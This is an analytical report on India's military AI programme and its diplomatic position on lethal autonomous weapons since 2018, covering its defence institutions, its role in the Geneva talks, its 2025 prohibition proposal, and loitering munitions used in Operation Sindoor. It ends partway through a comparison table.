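# India's military AI programme and its position on autonomous weapons since 2018

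## The 2018 task force and the military AI programme that followed

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action, though states have long disagreed on the exact wording of the definition. Three common terms describe the human role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running.

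The main forum for discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, has discussed LAWS in Geneva since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires armed forces to tell fighters from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks that would cause too much civilian harm relative to the military gain (proportionality) and to take care to spare civilians (precaution).

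Since 2018, India's defence ministry has drawn up a plan for military AI and carried out parts of it. The Indian diplomat Amandeep Gill chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva in 2017 and 2018. India helped to draft principles on these weapons there, but has resisted opening negotiations on a binding treaty.

### The task force

The Department of Defence Production, the part of the defence ministry that oversees India's state-owned arms companies, set up the task force on 2 February 2018. Some official texts give the date as March, including the ministerial answer to Parliament in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, but the task force had already held its first meeting on 10 February, according to *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018). The founding order, quoted in the magazine FORCE, described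 AI as a dual-use technology that can drive economic growth and also has "potential to provide military superiority".

N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group, led the task force. FORCE counted 18 members, while GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* gives 17. They came from the army, navy and air force, the defence ministry, the state electronics company Bharat Electronics, the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, universities and think tanks. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, Gulshan Rai, was also a member. Neither account mentions a member from the Ministry of External Affairs, which handles India's policy in Geneva.

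One member, R. Shashank Reddy of the think tank Carnegie India, wrote that spring about a recent report on AI and the economy by a separate task force under the commerce ministry. Reddy (2018), in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision*, praised the report's section on ethics but found its treatment of national security perfunctory. He presumed that the civilian group had left the subject to the defence task force. If so, any official thinking about limits on military AI would have to come from the defence side.

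The ministry gave the task force a wide remit. Its goals included a "tactical deterrent in the region", developing "intelligent, autonomous robotic systems", looking ahead to "potential transformative weaponry", mitigating catastrophic risk and keeping a check on non-state actors. Under its terms of reference, the task force had to study how India could become a significant power in military AI in the air, at sea, on land and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare, covering offensive needs, defensive needs and ways to counter an enemy's AI. It also had to suggest arrangements for AI safety within the defence sector. The published goals and terms do not mention international law. The discussion at the second meeting, on 28 April, was much more modest than the remit. Members talked about software that learns normal behaviour from a large body of data and flags whatever departs from it.

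Chandrasekaran's group handed its report to the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on 30 June 2018. The ministry issued a short summary, which *Defence sector to use AI/ML* reproduced, but it does not appear to have published the full report. A fuller list of the main recommendations came out only in March 2022, when the junior defence minister, Ajay Bhatt, answered a question in Parliament. According to that answer, in Indian Defence Industries, the task force wanted:

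- a defence AI strategy that formed part of defence strategy as a whole
- a high-level council and a project agency
- a data management framework, with an office and an officer to run it
- larger data centres and a central network of test beds
- a framework for working with industry and start-ups and for handling intellectual property
- AI courses in all defence training centres
- Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years (a crore is ten million, so this is 10 billion rupees, about $145 million at the time)

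Neither the summary nor the 2022 list contains anything on autonomous weapons, human control or IHL. The summary also omits AI safety and offensive needs, which were both part of the task force's terms of reference. The task force may have dealt with these two subjects in the unpublished text.

### The order of February 2019

The Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*, a four-page order dated 8 February 2019, remains the programme's founding document. It created the Defence AI Council (DAIC), which the defence minister chairs. The other members are the three service chiefs, the defence secretary, the secretary for defence production, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO, the ministry's research arm), the financial adviser, the cyber security coordinator, the chief of the Integrated Defence Staff and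 "eminent representatives" of industry and academia. The council must meet twice a year. Its job is to set direction, resolve problems with data sharing and review proposals to acquire technology and start-ups.

The same order created the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) to run the work. DAIPA chooses a common set of software tools, sets development standards, ranks proposed uses, releases money as projects reach milestones and checks that they are delivered on time. The secretary for defence production heads it ex officio, and its members represent the services, DRDO, the state companies, academia and industry. The order makes no provision for full-time staff. It also concentrates authority in the secretary, who is member secretary of the council that directs DAIPA and runs the department responsible for the companies that build many of the systems.

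The ministry adopted less on data than the task force had proposed. The order does not create a data management office, but the council gives guidance on data sharing, and DAIPA may spend money on cleaning and preparing data. The services later filled part of this gap. Bhatt told Parliament that by March 2022 they had written data policies and appointed data management officers. The order also gives companies seats on both bodies and makes DAIPA responsible for a policy on choosing and contracting "strategic industry partners". It requires every defence training centre to work out what AI courses it needs and to offer them.

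Only two lines of the order concern limits on the use of AI. The council is to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI in defence, and to set policies that deter "social and technology misuse". The order does not mention autonomous weapons, IHL or human approval of attacks. By then the GGE, chaired by Gill, had already drafted most of its Guiding Principles on LAWS, the first of which affirms that IHL applies to all weapons systems, but the order includes none of that language.

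### Money and projects

The ministry promised DAIPA Rs 100 crore a year for five years and told each of the three service headquarters to earmark another Rs 100 crore a year from its own budget. The total of Rs 400 crore a year was two-fifths of what the task force had requested. Five days after the order, the law firm Economic Laws Practice judged Rs 100 crore a year too little for one of the world's largest militaries in a client note, *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Indian Defence Services* (2019). The firm overlooked the services' share, so the shortfall was smaller than its note implied. Even so, the full Rs 400 crore would equal about 1.5% of DRDO's budget for 2025–26.

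It is not clear how much of this was spent. In a reply of 1 August 2022, which appears in India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*, Bhatt confirmed that the department had earmarked Rs 100 crore a year for AI projects for the armed forces. Neither of his 2022 replies includes a figure for actual spending by DAIPA or the services. The charge that India has been slow to spend on military AI may well be true, but these figures are not enough to establish it.

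Members of Parliament have raised broader complaints about defence funding. In December 2025, according to The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds*, a parliamentary committee pressed the defence ministry to spend all its funds. The ministry assured the committee that the armed forces and DRDO would have adequate budgetary support, and the defence minister approved an extra Rs 500 crore for DRDO's advanced technology projects. Takshashila Institution's *New Tech, New Tenacity, Old Tensions?* (2026) reports that the defence committee had earlier asked repeatedly for a modernisation fund whose unspent money would carry over each year. The government refused, arguing that Parliament would still have to approve the spending annually and that the money would sit idle. In March 2026 the committee dropped the request for the fund and recommended a separate budget head for "Critical & Latest Technology",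 which would at least make the spending easier to trace.

Better figures exist for projects, though they seem to stop in 2022. On 28 March of that year Bhatt reported that the state-owned defence companies had identified 61 AI projects and completed 26. In July the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products, Business Standard reported. According to the text of his remarks on his website, he cited Vladimir Putin's line that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and said India had no such ambition but needed to be strong enough in AI that "no country can even think of ruling us". By 1 August the state-owned companies had completed 40 of 70 projects, raising the completed share from 43% to 57% in four months.

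These numbers show little beyond activity, because Bhatt did not define "completed", and the word would cover both a finished prototype and a system in daily use with a regiment. The 75 products are a separate count from the 70 projects. The record on training is a little firmer. By August 2022 the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology had taught AI and machine learning to more than 1,000 people, and the air force had set up a unit to build applications, including one for planning campaigns.

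### Plans and gaps in 2025 and 2026

The army named 2025 its "Year of Technology Absorption". That year the Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of the three services, issued a Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap covering the next 15 years, which proposed a range of uses for AI. Gowri (2025) surveyed these plans in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an Indian think tank, and criticised the institutions behind them. She found no explicit, enforceable rules for defence AI and no penalties for ignoring existing guidance. Defence and intelligence organisations, she wrote, were building their AI systems in silos, which DAIC and DAIPA exist to prevent.

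The ministry conceded part of this in June 2025, when its officials gave evidence to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology for its report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). They described military data as fragmented, often classified and without common standards, and acknowledged a "definite gap" in data fit for training AI. They also said that India depends on imported graphics processors. The measures they called essential included a classified "data and compute backbone", national ranges for testing AI and autonomy, and stronger safety, ethics and accountability for AI in combat. The ministry was still asking for something very like the data framework and network of test beds that the task force had recommended in 2018.

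In the same evidence, the ministry listed LAWS among new domains with "significant R&D efforts". ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026) attributed this work to DRDO, but the committee's text credits state companies, other organisations, academia and start-ups. The entry gives no project names or definition, so it does not establish that anyone in India is building a weapon with the human out of the loop. Officials complained that autonomy in weapons has no agreed definition.

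When the committee asked about benefits and risks, the ministry answered that autonomous weapons act as a force multiplier, reach areas that troops cannot and keep soldiers out of dangerous missions. It also said that techniques based on machine learning are "not amenable for verified decision making" and are therefore likely to produce unintended outcomes as well. The ministry saw more promise in "semi-automatic control", with AI supplying a recommendation. That sounds like a human in the loop, though the ministry did not use the term or commit to a rule. ThePrint noted that the report names no oversight body and no planned legislation. The 2019 order requires the DAIC to review ethical use, but the ministry did not tell the committee whether or how the council had done so.

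Gowri treats the loop terms as stages. Military users of AI start with a human in the loop, move to a human on the loop as the system proves accurate, and reach a human out of the loop once they trust it enough. She favours starting with a human in the loop and moving on gradually. Her paper is not official policy, and it takes the sequence from an article on automating corporate data governance, where mistakes are far less serious than they are with weapons. It does show that an argument for human control can rest on the immaturity of the technology. Such an argument weakens as the technology improves, unlike one based on legal responsibility.

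The largest new step came in October 2026, when Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian company that trains large AI models. The agreement lasts five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). The three services will share foundation models and systems for interpreting maps and sensor data, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). If Sarvam delivers, this would address two of Gowri's complaints, the silos and the reliance on foreign cloud services. It also brings general-purpose AI closer to the use of force, because the work includes target acquisition and "data fusion across the sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain that runs from detecting a target to firing at it. The parties say that humans will keep oversight of operational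 decisions, but that could mean approving each attack or only being able to stop one.

### The trustworthy AI framework

The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework is the closest the ministry has to a set of rules for such systems. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, and Samir V. Kamat, the chairman of DRDO, launched it on 17 October 2024. Chauhan stressed that military AI must withstand attacks by an adversary (DRDO, 2024). The framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy (The Week, 2024).

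The framework turns the principles into criteria that an evaluator can check. Separate guidelines give developers specific measures for meeting these criteria in the AI pipeline, the steps from gathering data to putting a system into service. For a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, reliability would presumably mean testing it in dust or poor light, and security would mean testing whether an enemy could fool it with paint or corrupt the images it learned from. Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024), a study aid for civil service candidates, calls the framework risk-based, which usually means that scrutiny rises with the harm a failure could do. The ministry also told Parliament that it plans logging and monitoring after deployment. The public descriptions give little more detail, with no pass mark and no indication of who could refuse a system that failed.

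The framework does not seem to be binding. Gowri found that defence AI governance in India relies on internal practice rather than legislation. In its evidence to the committee, the ministry recommended adopting "ETAI Framework or other" for developing trustworthy systems, which is not how officials usually refer to a mandatory standard. The ministry could make the framework binding by writing it into procurement contracts, but none of these accounts mentions such a clause.

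India presented the framework in Geneva on 15 June 2026, at informal UN exchanges on military AI that are separate from the GGE. It co-sponsored the meeting and held a side event on the framework the same day. NDTV reported that Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told delegates that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human judgement must remain throughout the life of an AI system. He said that the views states had sent to the UN showed "universal agreement" that IHL applies to military AI, and that nearly every country had warned of advanced AI reaching non-state actors. He wanted discussion of autonomous weapons to stay close to "operational realities" and to respect national jurisdictions. He also said the framework could inform wider international deliberations.

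Singh's speech focused on human responsibility, while the framework's five principles mostly concern whether a system works as its makers intend. A weapon that reliably hits the type of vehicle it was built to hit could score well on robustness and security with no human in the loop. The five principles include neither human control nor proportionality, the IHL test of whether a particular strike would do excessive harm to nearby civilians.

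## Amandeep Gill's chairmanship of the Geneva talks, 2017–2018

Amandeep Singh Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms control in Geneva, from 2016 to 2018. He trained as an electronics engineer, joined the diplomatic service in 1992 and holds a doctorate in "nuclear learning in multilateral forums", according to Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). The Verge's *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) reports that he had worked on the nuclear test ban treaty and India's civil nuclear agreements, and had sat on "India's Artificial Intelligence Task Force". This was probably the commerce ministry's task force, since the published accounts of the defence task force mention nobody from the foreign ministry.

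### The creation of the GGE and the powers of its chair

After three years of informal expert meetings, the parties to the CCW decided at their Fifth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016, to set up a formal group, the GGE, that would meet for ten days in 2017 (United Nations, 2017). Tehmina Janjua, a Pakistani diplomat, presided over the conference, and Amandeep Gill of India chaired the new group. The first session of 2017 was cancelled for lack of funds because some parties had not paid their contributions, as another Pakistani ambassador explained in the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2017). The group therefore had only five days of meetings that year, in November.

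The chair of a consensus body cannot call a vote or overrule an objection, but he can shape the discussion. Gill circulated a "food-for-thought" paper before the first session, invited panels of experts and gave delegations the first draft of the report. He also wrote a summary of each year's debate on his own responsibility. In an article in the UN's magazine, the UN Chronicle, he called this summary "a practical device to capture the diversity of views without blocking progress" (United Nations, 2018). Disputed opinions went into the summary, and the conclusions kept only what every state could accept. In the 2018 report, the agreed part takes up about four pages and the summary about twelve.

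Gill's statements as chair are weak evidence of what India wanted. "As chair, I don't have a view on what option states should take," he told The Verge in August 2018. By then, The Verge was describing him as a former ambassador who was about to run the staff of a UN panel on digital cooperation. India's own delegation spoke separately at the talks on 13 November 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

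India had set out its national position a month earlier in New York, in a statement published by its Permanent Mission to the UN. It welcomed the GGE and asked for a "continued substantive mandate", adequate funding and the participation of all stakeholders. It also praised the CCW for weighing humanitarian concerns against military necessity. The statement neither supported nor opposed a treaty on LAWS. According to Ray's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, India was more pointed in Geneva, where its delegates consistently warned against "premature, unnecessary" prohibitions, did not want the underlying technologies "stigmatized" and objected to rules that would widen the technological gap between countries.

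### The session of November 2017

Eighty-six countries attended the first session, from 13 to 17 November 2017 (Teicher, 2025, *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*). *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a daily bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reported that most states already regarded a legally binding instrument as the best option. France and Germany preferred a political declaration, not legally binding, that would affirm that humans make the final decision to use force and keep control of autonomous weapons. Other states held that existing law was enough.

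Gill presented his draft report on the fourth day, and the group adopted the final version on the fifth. States agreed that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, that the talks should not hamper civilian research and that the CCW was the right forum for the subject. In his United Nations article, Gill called the point about IHL "an important early assurance", though he conceded that it left open whether more law was needed. The group also recommended continuing in 2018 under the same mandate, which allowed it to discuss but not to negotiate. Acheson (2017) wrote in *In pursuit of the unizonk* that most states found this "a bit frustrating".

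Gill based the 2018 agenda on the 2017 conclusions. The first of its four items was characterisation, or how to describe the weapons at issue. The others were the human role in the use of force, the military uses of the technology and, last, the options for dealing with the risks, "without prejudging policy outcomes". In April the group spent two days on characterisation and reached the options only on the final Friday, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). States that wanted a treaty therefore spent most of the week discussing concepts before reaching the item that mattered most to them.

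### The two sessions of 2018

Gill did not press for a definition. His main tool was a diagram, the "sunrise slide", which divided a weapon's life into phases, from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to use and subsequent review. Delegations discussed what people should do in each phase. He also gave them a table of words to combine, so that one state could speak of "maintaining meaningful human control" and another of "ensuring appropriate human judgment" without either having to give way.

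This approach made agreement easier, but it also made the meaning of control less strict. If human control can be spread over a weapon's whole life, a state can argue that its engineers and commanders exercised it before the attack began. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes an extreme example of such control that delegations heard about. A gunner selects a target area and fires an anti-tank shell that releases two munitions. Each scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call the munitions back. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries.

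The session of 9 to 13 April brought the number of states calling for a ban to 26, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti were the newcomers, although China wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law, although France was promoting a declaration.

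The group met again from 27 to 31 August, two months after the defence task force submitted its report in New Delhi. This time, states formally proposed new mandates. According to the United Nations report, Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted the group to start work on a binding treaty that would guarantee "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of LAWS. Germany suggested the smaller step of exploring and agreeing options for an "Outcome Document" of unspecified legal status.

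Neither proposal was adopted. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States "strongly opposed any new treaty", according to Human Rights Watch (2018), and wanted to explore the possible benefits of the weapons instead. Human Rights Watch did not name India among them, but a government with doubts about a treaty could leave these states to oppose it. ICT4Peace (2018) reported that the session ran eight hours over time and ended at 1:10 on Saturday morning, with a recommendation to meet for another ten days in 2019 under the existing mandate.

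### The ten "possible guiding principles"

The August session did produce ten "possible guiding principles", which states affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Half of them concern law and responsibility:

- IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
- Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
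- States must ensure accountability for these weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".
- A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
- Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, that is, treat it as if it were a person.

Two more principles deal with risk. States should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the danger that the weapons will spread or reach terrorists. They should also assess and reduce risks while designing, testing and deploying any weapons system. Two others protect the technology. States should consider how it might help them uphold IHL, and policy should not hamper its peaceful uses. The last principle endorses the CCW as "an appropriate framework" that balances military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

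The fullest critique is *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. Moyes thought the principle on such reviews added nothing, since it only repeats what the treaty already requires of states. He was harsher about the principle on upholding IHL, which he traced mainly to the United States and thought presented new weapons as a protection for civilians. He saw some promise in the principle on risk assessment, because its loose wording could cover harms that IHL does not count, such as the cumulative effect of many attacks.

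Moyes also dismissed the first principle as a "straw man", because no state had ever denied that IHL applied. According to Ray, however, the United States and Russia questioned in August 2018 whether IHL could apply to autonomous weapons at all, which, if true, would have made the principle a real concession. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports instead that the two countries objected to a reference to international human rights law. This is more plausible, since both had accepted the conclusion on IHL nine months earlier, and Ray may have confused the two bodies of law.

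The final text omits human rights law. This matters because IHL covers only armed conflict, and a government might also use such weapons in policing. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries that includes India, had named both bodies of law in its October 2017 statement, with which India had associated itself.

The more serious omission is human control. According to Gill's summary, delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept", yet the principles do not require a person to approve an attack, supervise it or be able to stop it. A separate passage of the agreed text comes closest. Under it, human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", but only where feasible and if necessary to comply with IHL. The principles also do not define LAWS, prohibit any particular weapon or provide a way to check what states do, and the anti-tank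 shell could probably satisfy all ten.

### The eleventh principle

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the group in 2019. In March, states dropped the word "possible" from the title, which Ethics and Technology (2019) called the only concrete progress of that session. Later that year they added a principle that human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of these weapons complies with international law, and that the quality and extent of that interaction should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. This was the first principle to link what people do with a weapon to whether its use is lawful, but it does not specify what they must do, and it does not use the word "control". The CCW parties adopted all eleven principles in November 2019.

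The 2018 report contains ten of the eleven guiding principles. The eleventh came from the 2019 session, according to the summary of that year's report in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and Gill did not chair that session. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) nevertheless links the drafting of all eleven to India's two years in the chair. Gill can fairly take credit for the ten and for some of the groundwork on the eleventh, since the 2018 report called for more discussion of human-machine interaction.

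### Two assessments of the chairmanship

The main argument for Gill's chairmanship is that the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan all took part in 2018 and accepted the text, which any of them could have blocked. The formal group had reached its first substantive conclusions in 2017, and the 2018 principles put them in a form that other bodies could quote. Anja Kaspersen, who headed the UN disarmament office in Geneva at the time, told the Carnegie Council that the principles showed foresight, for instance in connecting autonomous weapons with cyber security when few diplomats did so. She had worked closely with Gill, so her judgement is not independent.

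Gill wrote in his United Nations article that making policy among many governments requires a "patient build-up of common ground", and that states could use the principles to construct any of the options under discussion, including a binding one. He also doubted that a treaty would be enough, telling The Verge that governing the technology only at the international level, while ignoring national rules and industry, had little chance of success.

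Campaigners thought the process let a few military powers decide how fast it moved. Most states had wanted a binding instrument since the first session, but after two years they had only non-binding principles and another round of talks. Human Rights Watch warned that the longer a ban took, the greater the chance that the weapons would arrive first. The group had recommended ten days of meetings for 2019 but met for only seven.

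Gill could not have delivered a negotiating mandate, because five states opposed one and no chair can override them. But his method made it easy for states to refuse a treaty. They could accept the principles and appear constructive without conceding anything, because the text contained no deadline and no commitment to go further.

The outcome also suited India, which later cited the principles when it argued that a treaty was premature, but this does not show that Gill was steering the talks for New Delhi. The language about balancing military necessity and humanitarian concerns echoes India's statement of October 2017, but Pakistan's ambassador described the CCW in similar terms that month. In February 2023 Gill, by then the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, still defended starting with principles, but he told the Carnegie Council that "time is of the essence" and that the talks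 needed to produce results.

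## What India proposed to prohibit in 2025, tested on its own weapons

India submitted a three-page working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, to the GGE on 16 May 2025. In it, India supported prohibiting some autonomous weapons, a concession given that its delegates had earlier warned against premature prohibitions.

India and Pakistan had stopped fighting less than a week earlier. The fighting began on 7 May with Operation Sindoor, in which India struck nine sites it linked to terrorist groups, after gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir (Pradhan, 2025, *Silent Wings Over Vermilion Skies*). Over the next few days both sides launched drones and missiles. Some of the Indian drones could search for targets by themselves, which raises the question of how many of India's own weapons the proposal would affect, and which ones.

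### The prohibition and its conditions

India's 2025 proposal would prohibit the use of "fully autonomous LAWS which cannot be used in compliance with IHL". The prohibition would cover only use, so a state could still develop, build and export these weapons. The GGE would work out rules for the use of all other LAWS, and each state would apply them "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Safeguards such as automatic deactivation, testing and operator training would be voluntary. These safeguards overlap with the defence ministry's trustworthy AI framework.

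This two-tier design was not new. Seven European states, including France and Germany, had proposed in 2022 to prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with IHL and to require the rest to comply, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. India's version differs mainly in its conditions for which weapons count:

- Full autonomy means a "human out of loop" across target identification, selection and engagement taken together. If a person still performs one of the three, the weapon is apparently not fully autonomous.
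- A weapon counts as lethal only if both its design and its use make it so.
- The rules should cover LAWS "designed for use against humans".
- Weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop fall outside the rules.
- Uncrewed vehicles also fall outside.

The last condition is the hardest to interpret because it excludes uncrewed vehicles, a term India did not define. Suppose an army fields an armed drone that patrols a border and fires at anyone who crosses, with no human involved at any stage. It was built to attack people and looks like the kind of weapon the talks are about, but it is also an uncrewed vehicle. India may have meant only that lacking a crew does not by itself make a drone a LAWS. Taken literally, though, the condition excludes this drone and every armed robot and uncrewed boat, which leaves little more than fixed guns.

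The exclusion of weapons "already in use" would also exempt any system that entered service with a human on the loop before an agreement, even though an identical system introduced afterwards might be regulated. This would give governments a reason to field such systems early.

### Human judgement before the attack

India called human judgement and oversight "essential" in the May paper, but added that they could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. It went further on 2 September, when the GGE was discussing a draft by its chair that used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Without rejecting the phrase outright, India (2025) pointed out that the group had accepted "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 as separate terms, and asked which features of a mission, target or environment would determine the context. It said the phrase did not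 imply continuous human involvement while a system operates, and that decisions at the design, programming and mission-planning stages should be able to satisfy it.

Strictly speaking, the September statement is compatible with the definition in the May paper. The paper defines full autonomy by who identifies, selects and engages the target, while the statement concerns how much human judgement is enough. A fully autonomous weapon could therefore meet the requirement for human judgement. But the requirement then excludes very little, since people use judgement in designing every weapon and planning every mission.

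The other option is to count those earlier decisions when determining whether a weapon is fully autonomous. The May paper gives this some support by describing autonomy as closely linked to the degree of human oversight and control. But a programmer would then be a human in the loop, so no weapon would be fully autonomous and the prohibition would apply to nothing. The two texts are consistent only if the condition of human judgement is weak.

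India's position rests on the reasonable idea that a planner who confines a weapon to one type of warship, in a patch of open sea, for twenty minutes may control the attack more tightly than an operator who approves targets at a glance. But India did not propose any minimum requirements for such planning. In *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution, Madhavan (2025) argues that limits of this kind matter most for weapons that wait over an area. A weapon that searches longer and farther may come across more wrong targets, so she wants states to restrict both range and endurance, which India's conditions do not take into account.

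### Munitions with an operator

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target or its operator picks one, then dives into it. India's main domestic model is the Nagastra-1, made by Solar Defence and Aerospace of Nagpur. The army took in 480 of them in 2024 and had added 450 of an improved version by October 2026, according to *Army inducts 450 desi kamikaze drones in largest single batch yet* (Rana, 2026). The Nagastra-1 carries a one-kilogram warhead up to 30 kilometres and can stay in the air for an hour. The crew can recall it and recover it by parachute if it finds no target or they abort the mission.

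The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in January 2026 that Nagastra drones had accurately struck terrorist targets during Operation Sindoor, SP's Land Forces reported. He was speaking at the manufacturer's factory and gave no details, but his statement does officially confirm that India used the weapon. The human role is less clear. Pradhan gives a range of 15 kilometres under remote control and 30 kilometres in an autonomous mode, but does not explain who selects the target in that mode.

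Another munition, the SkyStriker, comes from a joint venture between Israel's Elbit Systems and Alpha Design Technologies of Bengaluru. The army ordered 100 in August 2021. According to Bedi's *Indian Army orders locally produced loitering munitions*, the munition seeks targets the operator has marked as well as "targets of opportunity", and the operator can call off the strike up to two seconds before impact. OSMP, a reference catalogue of munitions, also lists the abort function. It is uncertain whether the SkyStriker was used in May 2025. The Free Press Journal's *India Used Indigenous ‘Suicide Drones’ In Retaliatory Strikes On Terror Camps* reported only that it was the model "believed" to have taken part.

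Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, advertises it in *Tactical Loitering Munitions for Covert and Precise Airstrikes* as "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, as a weapon that strikes "operator designated targets". Elbit seems to mean that the drone flies and homes in by itself. India's definition concerns who chooses the target, so Elbit's label does not make the SkyStriker fully autonomous in India's sense.

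### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) uses the same words for its Harpy munition, with better reason. According to IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the weapon "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" enemy radars and is "fire and forget". This is a manufacturer's claim, but Pradhan also calls the Harpy entirely autonomous. The crew chooses where and when to launch it, and the seeker then homes in on a radar's emissions.

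The same company's Harop can search an area for nine hours, and IAI's *HAROP* (2025) claims that it can locate and identify targets without prior intelligence. But a remote operator supervises the attack and can abort it, so the Harop is not fully autonomous under India's definition, even if software does all the searching.

India probably used both the Harpy and the Harop against Pakistani air defences on 8 May 2025. *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, a Royal Australian Air Force paper, reports that the two drones attacked radars and other systems at about 11 military sites. Vohra (2025), in *Operation Sindoor*, an article in an Indian defence journal, also names both among the weapons of the campaign. *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, says loitering munitions destroyed radar and missile systems but does not name the models. Pradhan, writing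 on the same day, noted that officials had not confirmed which weapons India had used. The evidence is better for the Harop, because Pakistan's military also described attacks by it.

The two governments disagreed about the results. India announced that it had neutralised an air defence system at Lahore. According to Dawn's *India’s ‘Israeli drone’ gamble*, a Pakistani military spokesman conceded that one drone had "partially succeeded" against a military target near the city and injured four soldiers. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 25 drones. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* judged the number of systems neutralised "almost negligible" compared with the number of drones launched, though it had only public data.

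### The swarm and the air defence network

In September 2021 the army ordered a drone swarm from NewSpace Research and Technologies, a Bengaluru start-up. The contract covered 100 aircraft of two types, and the company finished delivering them by March 2023, according to Kadidal's *Indian Army receives ‘swarming’ UAVs*. They can attack, carry out surveillance or relay communications within a 50-kilometre radius. None of the accounts of May 2025 cited here mentions the swarm.

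Army sources called the swarm a "man in the loop" system in ThePrint's *Swarm drones being inducted into mechanised forces of Indian Army*, but also said that its drones could "operate autonomously with minimum human intervention". According to IADB, a trade publication, the drones divide up tasks, fly to the area and search it by themselves. Their software recognises tanks, guns, vehicles and people and displays them on the control station's screen, where an operator can act on them. If this is accurate, the army sources' two statements are easier to reconcile, because the software identifies possible targets and a person decides which to attack. Janes reported that the defence ministry, after an earlier demonstration with NewSpace, listed "autonomous weapon systems" among the areas in which the army was investing heavily.

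The state company Bharat Electronics builds Akashteer, the army's automated air defence network. The network combines data from several radars into a single picture of the sky and helps direct guns and missiles. India used it on the night of 9–10 May 2025. PIB's *Akashteer* credits it with stopping "every inbound projectile". This promotional claim goes further than the government's other account, in which Indian infrastructure remained "largely unaffected".

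The same text describes "automated, real-time engagement decisions" and contrasts them with the manual decisions of older systems. It does not mention whether an officer must approve each shot. The government also advertises an "Autonomous Mode" for India's Akash air-defence missile, but this may only mean that a battery can fight when cut off from the wider network. The official accounts therefore do not document the human role in Indian air defence, although the government praised the performance of these weapons more than that of any others.

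### What the test shows

| System | Human out of the loop at every stage? | Designed for use against people? | Under India's prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagastra-1 | No when under remote control; unclear in autonomous mode | Probably, among other targets | Outside, unless the autonomous mode selects human targets |
| SkyStriker | No, if the operator designates the target | Unclear | Outside |
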